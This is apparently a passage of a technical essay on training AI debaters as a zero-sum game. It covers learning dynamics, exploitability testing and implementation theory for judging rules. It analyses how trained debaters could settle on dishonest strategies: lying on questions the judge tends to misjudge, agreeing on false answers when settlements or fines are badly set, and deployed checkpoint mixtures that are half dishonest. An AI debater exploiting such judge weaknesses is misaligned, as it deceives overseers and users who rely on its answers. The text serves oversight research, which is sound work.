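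The averages have to be taken separately for each player. As Mertikopoulos and colleagues state, the players' separate frequencies in a coarse correlated equilibrium of a zero-sum game form a Nash equilibrium once the correlation between them is removed. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) goes too far in stating that every such coarse correlated equilibrium is itself a Nash equilibrium. If two players of rock-paper-scissors always throw the same sign, each sign a third of the time, neither would gain by committing to one fixed sign, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the players' choices are correlated and a player who knew the pattern could win every time.

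### Cycles and outward spirals

The strategies may never converge, even when their averages do. Suppose one player chooses a number x to make the product xy large and the other chooses y to make it small. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, x becomes x + ηy and y becomes y − ηx. Each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64, in 100 steps.

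The players circle the equilibrium while drifting away from it. If they start at x = 1 and y = 0, the average of their first 100 positions is about 0.26 from the equilibrium, but the last position is 1.64 away. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not stop it. With a step size of 0.01, the distance still grows by 5% over 1,000 steps. If the players take turns instead of moving together, they stay on an ellipse around the equilibrium and neither converge to it nor drift away.

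Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that this behaviour is typical of follow-the-regularised-leader, a large family of learning rules. Each player keeps a running total of what every move would have earned, then picks the mixed strategy that maximises this total minus a penalty, which usually discourages putting all the probability on one move. Hedge belongs to the family, and so, in continuous time, does the replicator. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their moves, then in continuous time almost every path of play returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This follows because a certain measure of distance from equilibrium stays constant and the dynamics preserve volume in the space of payoff totals, which means that a region of starting points can never shrink to a single point. Regret per round falls like 1/t, which is faster than any rule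 can guarantee in discrete rounds against an arbitrary opponent. A developer therefore cannot tell from regret, even when it falls very fast, whether the final policy is near equilibrium.

Most debates have no equilibrium of that kind, because many of the available statements are never worth making. The same paper shows that play then converges towards the moves that appear in at least one equilibrium, and can keep cycling among them. Play is certain to settle on one strategy pair only if the game has a single equilibrium and neither player randomises in it.

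This result is encouraging for debate if every equilibrium uses only honest statements. Even when the equilibria mix several honest lines of argument and the debaters keep changing how they argue, the probability of dishonest statements goes to zero. Training then passes the inclusion test for the answers, even though the strategies never converge. But equilibrium play may also mix honest and dishonest statements, for instance when the judge can check only a few claims and the debaters do not know which. The honesty of the deployed debater would then depend on where in the cycle training stopped. The theorem also assumes exact payoffs and does not cover the softmax policy gradient, whose extra factor of π(a) takes it outside the family.

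### Steps that make the last policy converge

The *extragradient* method corrects the outward spiral with a trial step. Each player works out where an ordinary step would lead, computes the gradient there, and uses it to step from the original position. For the payoff xy and a step size of 0.1, this reduces the distance from the equilibrium to about 0.61 of its starting value after 100 steps. *Optimistic* methods get almost the same effect with one gradient per step. They assume that the next change in the gradient will repeat the last one, so each player uses 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁ instead of the current gradient gₜ. The distance after 100 steps is again about 0.61 of its starting value.

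These methods also work for other payoffs. Hsieh and colleagues present an optimistic method that needs no tuning in advance and converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with convex-concave payoffs if all players use it. If the opponent does something else, the method's total regret is still of order √T.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, prove that optimistic and extragradient versions of follow-the-regularised-leader converge quickly to equilibrium in harmonic games. In a harmonic game, for every combination of moves, a weighted sum of what the players would gain or lose by each possible deviation is zero. These games can have many players and need not be zero-sum. They include every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the moves, but not every zero-sum game. Under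 a mild further condition, and with a small constant step size η, the last iterate's divergence from equilibrium is at most a constant times exp(−γη²t) after t steps. The ordinary versions of these methods move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate, at least in harmonic games where payoffs come from pairwise interactions.

The exponent contains η², so halving the step size makes convergence take four times as long. The constant γ also depends on the game and could be tiny. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, a 2026 paper on a related method, lists as an open problem whether any method can achieve a geometric rate that depends only on the size of the game. For zero-sum games with useless moves, Lazarsfeld and colleagues cite a 2021 result that gives a geometric rate for optimistic Hedge, assuming the equilibrium is unique.

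All of these results assume that players know the expected payoff of every move, but debaters don't know these payoffs. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) shows that a player who sees only its own payoff and the opponent's move can make the last iterate's gap shrink like 1/√t after t rounds, the best rate that averaging can achieve. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) later improved the dependence on the number of moves. With d moves per player, the gap is of order √(d/t), ignoring logarithmic factors, which matches the best known lower bound for averages. This feedback is realistic for debate, because debaters read each other's statements. But the bound is informative only once the number of rounds exceeds the number of moves, and no training run can last that long if every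 possible paragraph is a move.

Noise weakens the simple remedies too. If each gradient in the xy example has independent random error with standard deviation σ, the extragradient method stays at a typical distance of about 1.4σ from equilibrium. Shrinking the step size doesn't help, because it reduces the noise and the pull towards equilibrium by the same proportion. Players can get closer by making the trial step larger than the real step. With a trial step of 0.1 and a real step of 0.01, the typical distance falls to about 0.33σ.

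Another approach keeps the penalty for drifting from a reference policy but moves the reference during training, so that the players don't stop at the solution of the penalised game. They solve that game, adopt its solution as the new reference, and repeat. In the xy example, if each player's penalty is half its squared distance from the reference, each reset brings the pair closer to the true equilibrium by a factor of √2, so ten resets reduce the distance to 1/32 of its original value. A stronger penalty makes each stage easier to solve but moves the reference less. DeepMind used this approach with neural networks in DeepNash, a 2022 system that reached expert human level at the board game Stratego. This is good evidence that the approach can work in a very large zero-sum game, although Stratego has fixed rules for who wins and far fewer possible moves per turn than a debate.

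### What deploying an average would involve

A developer who relies on the averaging theorem has to deploy a random mixture of checkpoints, drawing one at the start of each debate and using it until the verdict. Drawing a new checkpoint every turn would be a different policy, which might combine one checkpoint's opening with another's incompatible defence.

Each debater must also draw its checkpoint independently of its opponent. If both use checkpoints from the same training step, they reproduce the correlated play of training, like the two players who always throw the same sign. The guarantee holds against an opponent that knows the whole mixture and tries to infer from the opening statement which checkpoint it faces, since a strategy y can include any such plan. It fails if the opponent learns in advance which checkpoint was drawn.

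For oversight, the greater problem is that the guarantee applies to win rates averaged over many debates. Averaging reproduces the equilibrium, including any dishonesty in it. If half of the checkpoints are mostly honest and half mostly dishonest, the mixture can be exactly at equilibrium, but a user with one question has an even chance of getting a mostly dishonest debater.

Developers can avoid storing the checkpoints by training one network to imitate all of them. Johannes Heinrich and David Silver used this idea for poker in 2016, training one network to find best replies and another to copy the player's past behaviour. Errors in the imitation can add to the gap. Developers can use less compute by keeping a pool of old opponents and training each new debater against a random draw from it. If every new debater were an exact best reply to the pool, this would be fictitious play, and Robinson's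 theorem would apply to the average.

### When the strategies are neural networks

The proof for average strategies uses linearity, since a player who mixes two strategies half and half gets the average of their payoffs. This also holds for a mixture of two networks, so the minimax theorem still applies to mixtures. But payoffs are not linear in the weights that training adjusts, and a network with weights halfway between those of two good debaters may write nonsense. Low regret would also require a debater to do nearly as well as the best fixed set of weights in hindsight, which gradient steps cannot generally find.

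If players can't randomise, a game may have no equilibrium. Suppose the first player chooses x and wants (x − y)² to be large, while the second chooses y and wants it to be small, with both numbers between −1 and 1. If the first player has to reveal x, the second copies it and the payoff is 0. If the second player has to reveal y, its best choice is 0, and the first gets 1 by choosing −1 or 1. Whoever moves second has the advantage, so no pair of fixed numbers is stable. Language models can randomise their words, which helps, but there may be no single setting of the weights that reproduces the mixture of strategies the equilibrium requires.

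Training can also stop at a *local* equilibrium, where no small change helps either player but a large one would. Suppose a debater's style depends on one parameter θ. Its persuasiveness f(θ) has a low peak of 0.1 at θ = 0, which might be an evasive style, and a high peak of 0.3 at θ = 3, which might be careful refutation, with a valley between them. A debater with parameter θ beats an opponent with parameter φ with probability ½ + f(θ) − f(φ). If both debaters are at θ = 0, each wins half the time and their gradients are zero, but either could win 70% of the time by switching to θ = 3 if the other stayed put.

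Gradient play can converge to a point that is not a local equilibrium. Suppose the payoff is x²/2 + 2xy + y², where the first player chooses x to increase it and the second chooses y to decrease it. When y = 0, the payoff is x²/2, so the first player would gain by moving x away from 0 in either direction. Simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 still converge to x = y = 0, because changes in x lead to changes in y that push x back toward 0. A flat training curve therefore doesn't establish that both debaters have run out of local improvements.

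These failures come from the problem itself as well as from particular algorithms. Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis proved in 2021 that even an approximate local solution of a general non-convex min-max problem is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. A method that can only query the payoff's values and gradients can need exponentially many queries to find such a solution. Their proof uses constraints that link the two players' choices, so it doesn't directly cover two debaters with separate weights. Training can also succeed in particular games, such as Stratego, even if the general problem is hard in the worst case. But a developer can't infer from the zero-sum payoffs alone that training will find an equilibrium.

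### The number of possible arguments

Even without neural networks, the number of moves would be a problem. In a 2023 talk, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Elad Hazan described debate as a game with perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies and said that none of the algorithms in his textbook on the subject were useful for it. Hedge's *regret* grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves N, but the algorithm has to update N weights in every round.

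Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the learner can consult an *oracle*, a routine that searches all N moves in a fixed time per call. They hope a language model can serve as the oracle. A *pure* oracle returns the single best reply to the opponent's past moves, which is what a fictitious player needs. But an earlier lower bound by Hazan and Tomer Koren implies that, without further structure in the payoffs, a learner with a pure oracle needs running time that grows roughly as √N to achieve low regret.

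A *smooth* oracle adds a random bonus to every move's total payoff before picking the best. This is enough to run follow-the-perturbed-leader, which calls the oracle once per round and has external regret of order √(T log N). The randomness matters because an opponent who can predict a deterministic learner can make it lose every round of matching pennies, even though always playing one of the two moves would have won at least half the rounds. In a zero-sum debate, the averaging theorem requires only that both players have low external regret, so the roughly 100,000 rounds estimated earlier for 100-token statements would bring average play fairly close to equilibrium.

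Chen and colleagues' main contribution is an algorithm that also controls *internal* regret, the gain from replacing one particular move with another wherever the player used it. Their oracle searches over these replacements instead of moves, and the algorithm calls it roughly T log T times per round, where T is the total number of rounds. For T = 100,000, that is more than a million calls per round. If each call meant training a model to find a best reply, the algorithm would need far too much compute, and Hazan himself said that it was not yet practical.

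Buzaglo and colleagues add the assumption that the first player's payoff matrix has the form A = A₀ + ρA₁, where A₀ is 1 for the r moves in a hidden set and 0 for all others, the entries of A₁ can be anything between 0 and 1, and ρ is a constant below 1. A hidden move therefore always earns at least 1, and any other move earns at most ρ. Their algorithm starts with a list of one arbitrary move. For each move on the list, it repeatedly adds the best reply to the opponent's recent play, giving more weight to rounds in which it was more likely to use that move. Every best reply belongs to the hidden set, so the list never grows much beyond r moves, and swap regret is of order √(T r³ log r) regardless of N. A second component keeps external regret at √(T log N) if there is no hidden set.

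| Method | Oracle | Payoffs | Guarantee, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious play | Best reply to past moves | Any finite zero-sum game | Averages approach equilibrium, possibly very slowly |
| Follow-the-perturbed-leader | Best reply after random bonuses | Bounded | External regret √(T log N) |
| Chen and colleagues | Best replacement rule after random bonuses | Bounded | External and internal regret √(T log N) |
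| Buzaglo and colleagues | Best reply, with and without random bonuses | A hidden set of r better moves | Swap regret √(T r³ log r), external regret √(T log N) |

Read literally, the hidden-set condition cannot hold for both players in a win-lose debate. It would require coherent arguments to earn each player more than gibberish, whatever the opponent did in either case. Two coherent debaters would then earn more in total than two debaters writing gibberish, but each pair has only one win to share. A weaker condition avoids this contradiction by requiring only that, against any *given* opposing statement, every argument in the hidden set does better by some margin than every argument outside it. The proof step that keeps bad moves off the list of candidates seems to need only this weaker condition.

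Even the weaker condition may be too strong for debates about hard questions. Any relevant argument plausibly beats gibberish, but the set of relevant arguments is enormous. With r = 100, swap regret takes some 500 million rounds to fall to about 0.1 per round, and the number of rounds required grows faster than r³. The condition would be far more useful if the hidden set contained only honest arguments, but it would then assume that the judge prefers every honest argument to every dishonest one, which is most of what debate is supposed to establish. Buzaglo and colleagues consider their condition a good fit for debate, where some arguments consistently outperform irrelevant ones, and expect it to be restrictive mainly in other domains. They leave tests with language models to future work.

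Chen and colleagues ran an experiment with language models but did not train them. GPT-3.5 played both debaters and the judge on 100 questions about long texts, taken from the easier part of the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY. Only the debaters could read the text. One defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, for up to five rounds. In the control condition, every model always chose its most likely next word. In the other conditions, the experimenters added noise to the judge's probabilities before showing them to the debaters, had the debaters sample at a temperature of 0.8, or did both.

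Each change increased the share of correct verdicts, and doing both increased it most, with p = 0.045 in a one-tailed test against the control. The share of debates without a verdict also fell, with p = 0.035. This evidence is weak, since correcting the first p-value for the three treatments would raise it to about 0.135. The judge nearly always stayed close to even odds until a reminder in the fifth round that it had to decide. The theory also requires a different kind of noise, a random bonus for every possible argument that is added to payoffs accumulated over many debates. The experimenters assigned the answers and never measured regret, so the result isn't evidence about whether learning debaters would approach equilibrium or choose to be honest.

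### Exploitability

Nobody can compute the equilibrium of a language-model debate, so developers need a measure of distance from it that they can estimate. *Exploitability* is how much a best-responding opponent could gain against a fixed policy, compared with equilibrium play. In a debate that treats both sides alike, each side's win rate at equilibrium, called the value, is ½, so a debater's exploitability is its strongest opponent's win rate minus ½. If the roles differ and the value is unknown, the tester can find a best response to each debater and compare the same side's win rate in the two matchups. The unknown value cancels, and the difference is the duality gap. A gap of at most ε guarantees that neither player can gain more than ε by deviating, as Lazarsfeld and colleagues note for a general version of the measure.

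To estimate a debater's exploitability, a developer freezes the debater and trains a new opponent against it with the same judge, starting either from scratch or from the original base model. The developer then measures the new opponent's win rate on questions it has not seen. The debater's record against its own training partner can't replace this test, because two players who always throw rock will draw every game, yet a new opponent will soon beat either of them every time. A new opponent can also expose a local equilibrium that further joint training would not change.

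The estimate is only a lower bound, so a developer should report how much training the opponent received and try several starting points. Measuring small values also takes many debates. With 10,000 independent verdicts, a 50% win rate has a standard error of half a percentage point.

That precision matters when the judge is only slightly better than chance at telling truth from lies. In the example with an edge of m = 0.05, a debater that lies a fifth of the time has an exploitability of 0.01, which is two standard errors in such a test. The frequency of lying in that game equals exploitability divided by m. A developer who wants to infer honesty from low exploitability therefore also has to measure the judge's edge, by staging debates in which one side is known to be honest and the other to be lying.

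## Judging rules with penalties, payments or more than two debaters

The convergence guarantees for win-lose debate cover two debaters whose rewards always add up to the same total. Nash implementation usually falls outside this case, because Maskin's theorem requires at least three players and two-player mechanisms tend to rely on outcomes that are bad for both sides. A developer who applies these results might penalize both debaters for a long exchange, reward evidence that the judge can check, or add a third debater. Any of these changes can remove the guarantee that average play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

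The proof about average play requires the two debaters' rewards to sum to zero, and they don't if the judge can fine both. Low regret then implies only that average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues found that such an equilibrium can include strictly dominated moves.

A third debater causes the same problem even if the judge always picks exactly one winner. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two players' payoffs. This doesn't change the first two players' incentives, so a learning rule that found equilibria in every three-player zero-sum game would also find them in every two-player game.

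### Shapley's cycle

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a small two-player game in which fictitious play never settles, even on average. A version of it can arise in debate. Suppose an argument has three steps. The defender prepares to defend one and the critic attacks one. If they choose the same step, the judge pays the defender 1. Defending a step exposes the next one (step 1 follows step 3), so the judge pays the critic 1 for attacking the exposed step. Otherwise neither gets anything. The table lists the defender's payoff first.

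| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Defend 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Defend 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each step a third of the time. Suppose both start at step 1 and each always plays the best reply to the other's past moves. The critic switches to attacking step 2. The defender stays on step 1 until attacks on step 2 outnumber attacks on step 1, and then moves to step 2. The critic keeps attacking step 2 until the defender has spent more rounds there than on step 1, and then moves to step 3. With the defender's step listed first, play goes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 3), (3, 1) and back to (1, 1).

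Each stage lasts longer than the one before, because a player switches only when new moves outweigh a growing record of old ones. In the long run, the ratio between the lengths of successive stages is about 1.47, the solution of λ³ = λ² + 1. A full cycle therefore takes roughly ten times as long as the previous one. The averages keep cycling too, because each stage makes up about a third of the whole history by the time it ends. The players have no shared reason to stop, since their payoffs total 1 in every round of the cycle and would total only 2/3 at the equilibrium.

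Gradient learning also moves away from this equilibrium. Under replicator dynamics, a typical small displacement from it grows in proportion to e^(t/6). Softmax policy gradient has an extra factor of π(a), which is 1/3 here, so the displacement grows like e^(t/18). In rock-paper-scissors, the same calculation gives a growth rate of zero, which is why replicator play there circles the equilibrium.

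### Limits on every learning rule

A better learning rule may not remove such cycles. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no *uncoupled* dynamics, meaning those in which a player's adjustments do not depend on the other players' payoff functions, can guarantee convergence to Nash equilibrium. This holds even in games with only one equilibrium, so the difficulty is not just that players may aim for different equilibria.

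Hedge, the replicator and policy gradient with separate networks are all uncoupled, since each player needs only its own rewards. Economists usually don't know every player's reward function, but developers do, so they could instead use a learning rule that depends on all of them. A single network that plays both roles is already coupled in a sense, since the critic's rewards change weights that the defender also uses. But this coupling isn't designed to lead to an equilibrium.

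Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, studied learning rules that include chance, some of which converge almost surely to approximate equilibria. These rules work much like a random search, in which players keep strategies that are doing well and redraw the others, so they are unlikely to help when a debater has 10⁴⁷⁰ possible statements. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) gives a more encouraging result for games with many players, where a simple rule reaches a pure Nash equilibrium, in which nobody randomises, in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one. That result describes typical games of this kind, whereas a debate has few players and a designer chooses its rewards.

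*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the restriction to uncoupled rules and allows any continuous, deterministic rule without memory, even one that uses every player's payoffs. Its main example is a game with two players and three strategies each, whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of mixed strategies. No such rule can make all play flow steadily into the loop. The whole space would then have to shrink continuously onto the loop, which is impossible because only the loop has a hole. The argument also covers approximate equilibria, with tolerances up to about 0.09 when payoffs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and it still works after small changes to the payoffs.

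Milionis and colleagues' theorem rules out a strict kind of convergence, in which every equilibrium is a resting point and a quantity tracking progress falls everywhere else but stays constant across each connected set of equilibria. Their summary, that some starting points never lead to a Nash equilibrium, is too strong. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) points out that players who head in a straight line for one fixed equilibrium will reach it from anywhere.

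The example is also *degenerate*, which in a two-player game means that some strategy has more best replies than the number of moves it mixes. Almost all games are non-degenerate, but debates with several turns are usually degenerate, because two plans that differ only in their response to a statement nobody makes earn the same reward.

For non-degenerate games, the straight-line rule satisfies even the stricter definition, but someone has to compute the equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues therefore conjecture that the real obstacle is computational. They conjecture that if some rule had steps that were quick to compute and always converged to a Nash equilibrium, then P = PPAD, which would mean there is an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria. The conjecture covers rules that take exponentially many steps, as long as each step is quick to compute. They prove a version for rules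 that come with an easily computed measure of progress, assuming that the complexity classes PPAD and CLS differ. Gradient training has steps that are quick to compute, so if the conjecture and the usual assumption that P ≠ PPAD are right, it must fail to converge to a Nash equilibrium in some games. Neither claim shows which judging rules produce those games.

### Why strict equilibria attract learners

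Mixed equilibria are the main problem. When a player mixes several moves at equilibrium, all those moves earn the same, so the player has no incentive to restore the right proportions after a small disturbance. The proportions matter only because they keep the other players indifferent. As a result, if everyone uses all their moves, the growth rates of small disturbances under replicator dynamics add up to zero, so they cannot all be negative and the equilibrium cannot attract nearby play. Milionis and colleagues cite work from 2020 and 2021 that extends this result to equilibria in which only some players mix, for the whole follow-the-regularised-leader family and essentially all games.

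Play that starts near a strict equilibrium converges to it, because any deviation lowers the deviator's payoff. Suppose each player has two moves and deviating lowers the payoff by 0.1. When the others are at the equilibrium, replicator dynamics cut a player's probability of deviating from 5% to 0.1% in about 40 units of time. Softmax policy gradient also converges, but the same reduction takes about 4,900 units.

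Many games have no strict equilibrium, so Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023), in *The equivalence of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games*, study sets containing some moves for each player. Such a set is *closed under better replies* if any player who switches from a move inside it to one outside does worse, as long as the other players stay inside. Boone and Mertikopoulos prove that a set with this property attracts nearby play under regularised learning, and that no set without it is both stable and attracting. A strict equilibrium is the special case with one move per player.

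Suppose the defender and critic in the cycling game could also write gibberish, which always earns −1. The three sensible moves for each player form a closed set, so debaters that start near it will stop writing gibberish, but they may keep cycling among the three moves. Staying in the set is enough for implementation if every combination of moves in it produces the desired outcome. A developer who cares only whether answers are true could let the debaters keep changing their arguments indefinitely, as long as the honest arguments form a closed set.

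Closure is a weaker requirement than the hidden-set condition that Buzaglo and colleagues use, because honest arguments only have to do better when the other debaters are honest too. Its guarantee is also weaker, because it applies only to debaters that start near the honest set. Dishonest arguments can also form a closed set, which attracts debaters that start near it in the same way.

### Cabrales's test of the standard mechanisms

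An implementation theorem is more useful for predicting what learners will do if its good equilibria are strict and all the stable alternatives are also good. Cabrales (1996), in *Adaptive Dynamics and the Implementation Problem with Complete Information*, tested several well-known mechanisms this way. He modelled a population with several individuals in each role. One individual at a time could change its message, and it had some chance of switching to any message that earned at least as much as its current one.

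Cabrales began with a variant of Maskin's mechanism. In the original, a lone dissenter can gain by objecting only if the others are lying, and in the variant the planner also punishes a lone dissenter who has no valid objection. Each player names a whole number along with her report, and when more than one player dissents, whoever named the largest number gets her favourite outcome. He proved that, with probability one, play reaches an outcome the planner wants and stays there. The number contest, which critics had called unrealistic, helps because somebody always dislikes its result and can gain by changing her message. These changes eventually lead the players back to agreement.

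The proof requires that, for every false consensus, at least one player has a strict incentive to object, and that the planner can punish any one player without hurting the others. It also assumes that no player prefers another player's favourite outcome to the intended one.

Cabrales then replaced the contest with an outcome that everybody likes less than any outcome the planner wants. The new mechanism does not fully implement the rule in Nash equilibrium, because wide enough disagreement is a bad equilibrium in which no single player can escape the bad outcome. But the learners still leave it, because changing a message there does not make a player worse off, and they keep changing messages until they happen to agree.

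Gradient-trained debaters may not wander in this way, because the gradient is zero when every sampled statement incurs the same fine. They would have to sample an agreement by chance before training could reinforce it. If three debaters each independently give the true answer 10% of the time, all three will give it in one debate in a thousand. Cabrales left open how long his learners would take.

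The mechanisms of Abreu and Matsushima, which rely on iterated dominance, did less well. In the exact version, each player reports her own preferences, a neighbour's preferences and, many times over, the whole state. Once everyone agrees, a player can misreport her own preferences without lowering her payoff. Her neighbour then pays a fine for not matching the false report, so he changes his message. The fines for being first to disagree then lead the players to change their other reports to match, one at a time. Repeating this process can move the players from the truth to any false state.

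The virtual version prevents this by occasionally letting a player's report about her own preferences determine the outcome, so lying always slightly lowers her expected payoff. Truth-telling is then stable if players respond to even the smallest gains. If they ignore very small gains, the drift returns, and the gains from telling the truth shrink as the mechanism approaches the exact rule. For a debater whose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.18, detecting a difference of 0.01 at two standard errors takes about 2,600 samples of each option. The published article by Cabrales (1999) describes the dynamics of iterated-dominance implementation as "less stable", where the working paper had said "not stable".

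### Which rules better-response learners can implement

Cabrales and Serrano asked which rules any mechanism can implement when players only adjust towards better responses. In their model, each player has a fixed chance of revising her message in every period. If she does, she may switch to any message that gives her an outcome she likes at least as much, assuming the others repeat their last messages. Play eventually enters a *recurrent class*, a set of message combinations that play never leaves once it enters and that contains no smaller such set.

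A mechanism implements a rule *in recurrent strategies* if each recurrent class produces a single outcome, the rule allows that outcome, and every allowed outcome has a class that produces it. Implementation *in absorbing strategies* also requires each class to contain only one message combination, so that both the outcome and the messages stop changing.

Any rule that a mechanism implements in recurrent strategies must satisfy *quasimonotonicity*. Suppose the rule accepts outcome *a* in state θ, and everything that each player ranks strictly below *a* in θ is still strictly below it in another state φ. Then the rule must accept *a* in φ too. In a recurrent class that produces *a* in θ, any change of message by one player must either leave the outcome at *a* or give that player a strictly worse one, because otherwise play could move away from *a*. The same holds in φ, so play can stay at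 *a* there too.

Maskin's condition also counts alternatives that a player likes exactly as much as *a*, so the two conditions differ only when a player is indifferent between alternatives. Suppose that in state θ, player 1 prefers *z* to *z′*, players 2 and 3 prefer *z′*, and everyone dislikes a third outcome. Both *z* and *z′* are efficient. In state φ, player 1 is indifferent between *z* and *z′*. Choosing *z′* over *z* then helps two players and hurts nobody, so the efficient rule no longer selects *z*. No mechanism can implement this rule in Nash equilibrium, because the messages that produced *z* in θ are still an equilibrium in φ. Better-response learners can still implement it, because player 1 now loses nothing by switching, so play moves away from *z*.

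With three or more players, quasimonotonicity is sufficient when combined with *no worst alternative*, which requires that for every outcome the rule accepts, each player has a strictly worse one. The mechanism needs this to punish players who dissent without a valid objection. Otherwise, players would drift into dissent. Cabrales and Serrano cite a 2003 laboratory experiment in which people playing a similar mechanism reached the wanted outcome 80% of the time. Maskin's standard mechanism, without a worse alternative, reached it substantially less often.

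The same two conditions characterise the rules implementable in *strict* Nash equilibrium with at least three players, provided that every player's message can affect the outcome. Any rule that a mechanism implements in absorbing strategies is also implementable in strict Nash equilibrium. The converse holds only if the mechanism has no cycles, because players can keep cycling among their favourite outcomes even if we ignore non-strict equilibria. Strict Nash implementation is therefore the most relevant version of the theory for gradient-trained debaters, but a developer also has to rule out cycles.

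If a rule accepts several outcomes, a planner may be satisfied with reaching any of them. Cabrales and Serrano's original condition for this case applied to the full set of acceptable outcomes in each state. Their *Corrigendum* limits it to the outcomes that the mechanism actually produces. The correction does not affect debates about a question with one true answer, or the results on recurrent and strict Nash implementation.

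### Learners that make mistakes

Random mistakes might move debaters out of a bad equilibrium. Cabrales and Serrano (2011), in *Stochastically stable implementation*, let players occasionally choose a worse message by mistake and study where play spends almost all its time as mistakes become rare. They assume an economy in which everyone wants more of every good, with at least five players whose preferences are sufficiently varied. If all mistakes are equally likely, a mechanism can implement any efficient rule that guarantees each player a small amount of every good, even if the rule violates quasimonotonicity.

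Cabrales and Serrano prove their result by counting the mistakes needed to leave each agreement. In their mechanism, it takes three mistakes to leave the truthful agreement and at most two to leave a false one. If the chance of a mistake is 0.01, the players wait roughly 10,000 periods to leave a false agreement and a million to leave the truthful one. Rarer mistakes increase the share of time the players spend at the truthful agreement but lengthen both waits, and Cabrales and Serrano warn that convergence may take a very long time.

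The result also depends on which mistakes players make. In slides from 2007, Cabrales and Serrano assume that serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones, instead of equally likely, and three players are then enough. Gradient training fits neither assumption well. A language model's "mistakes" are the statements it samples with low probability, and those probabilities depend on its pretraining and past rewards. If neither debater ever samples the statement that would expose a false agreement, random variation in their other statements will not help.

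### Applying the conditions to debate

Suppose a developer assigns one debater the true answer and the other a false one, and wants the debater with the true answer to win. The loser then receives the lowest reward the judge can give, so the judge cannot penalize it further. If it is certain to lose, it earns the same reward whatever it writes, so no equilibrium with that outcome is strict. Its arguments can then drift, and the honest debater may stop getting practice at answering good ones. This is close to the instability that Irving and colleagues feared.

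A fallible judge can restore the condition by accident. If the dishonest debater wins 30% of the time with its best argument and 20% with any other, it has something to lose by switching arguments. A more reliable solution is to add a third level of reward, such as 1 for winning, 0 for losing after fair argument, and −1 for fabricating a quotation that the judge can check. Both debaters then receive more than the minimum reward when the honest one wins. Adding the same bonus to every reward would not help, because the loser would still receive the lowest one.

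The theory's conditions are easier to meet when debaters choose their own answers. If both give the true answer and each wins half the time, losing every time would be worse for either, so the no-worst-alternative condition holds. Quasimonotonicity is harder to establish because the theory relies on preferences that vary with the state, while each debater wants to win whatever the state. The judge can create that variation by turning an objection into a bet.

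Consider two debaters who each give either the true answer or the same false one. If they disagree, the judge pays 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser, and the honest debater wins with probability *a*. If they agree, each receives a settlement *s*. Objecting to a false agreement is worth *a*, while objecting to a true one is worth 1 − *a*. If

1 − a < s < a,

each debater prefers to object when the agreed answer is false and to settle when it is true. The truth is then the better answer whatever the other debater does, so it is the only equilibrium and it is strict. Two debaters are enough because the judge can tell which of two conflicting reports is true more often than chance. In Maskin's setting, the planner cannot tell at all.

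Plain win-lose debate has *s* = ½, which satisfies the condition whenever the judge is right more than half the time. Raising the settlement can make agreeing on the false answer a second strict equilibrium, as happens with *a* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.7. In that case, if both debaters start with the same probability of telling the truth, they end up agreeing on the false answer under replicator dynamics whenever that probability is below 25%. Fining both debaters for disagreeing has the same effect as raising the settlement, because it makes objecting less attractive. With *a* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.5, any joint fine above 0.1 makes agreeing on the false answer a strict equilibrium.

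The condition must hold for the questions on which the debaters might lie, and *a* must be the judge's accuracy against trained debaters. A judge with an average accuracy of 60% may be right only 40% of the time on some type of question. If the debaters can recognise those questions, lying becomes the strict equilibrium on them, even with *s* = ½.

### Paying learners to reach a chosen equilibrium

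When several equilibria are stable, a developer can try to move the debaters to a particular one by paying them. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) shows how to do this for learners with low external regret if the target is a pure Nash equilibrium. Whenever other players depart from the target, the payer compensates a player who follows it, so that following it is never worse than the alternatives. An alternative can still be equally good, so the payer adds a small bonus α for following the target.

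A player now loses at least α with every departure. If the players' regrets add up to ε per round, the players can depart in at most about ε/α of the rounds. The payer spends roughly α on bonuses in a normal round and makes larger payments only after a departure. Setting α near √ε balances these two kinds of payment, and the paper bounds both the average payment and the average distance from the target by 2√ε.

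The payments shrink slowly. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and two Hedge learners choosing among 1,000 moves, the bound is about 0.22 after 100,000 rounds and still 0.07 after ten million. The average payment goes to zero, but the total must keep growing, because with any fixed budget, learners can have regret of order √T and still spend all but a limited number of rounds at a worse equilibrium.

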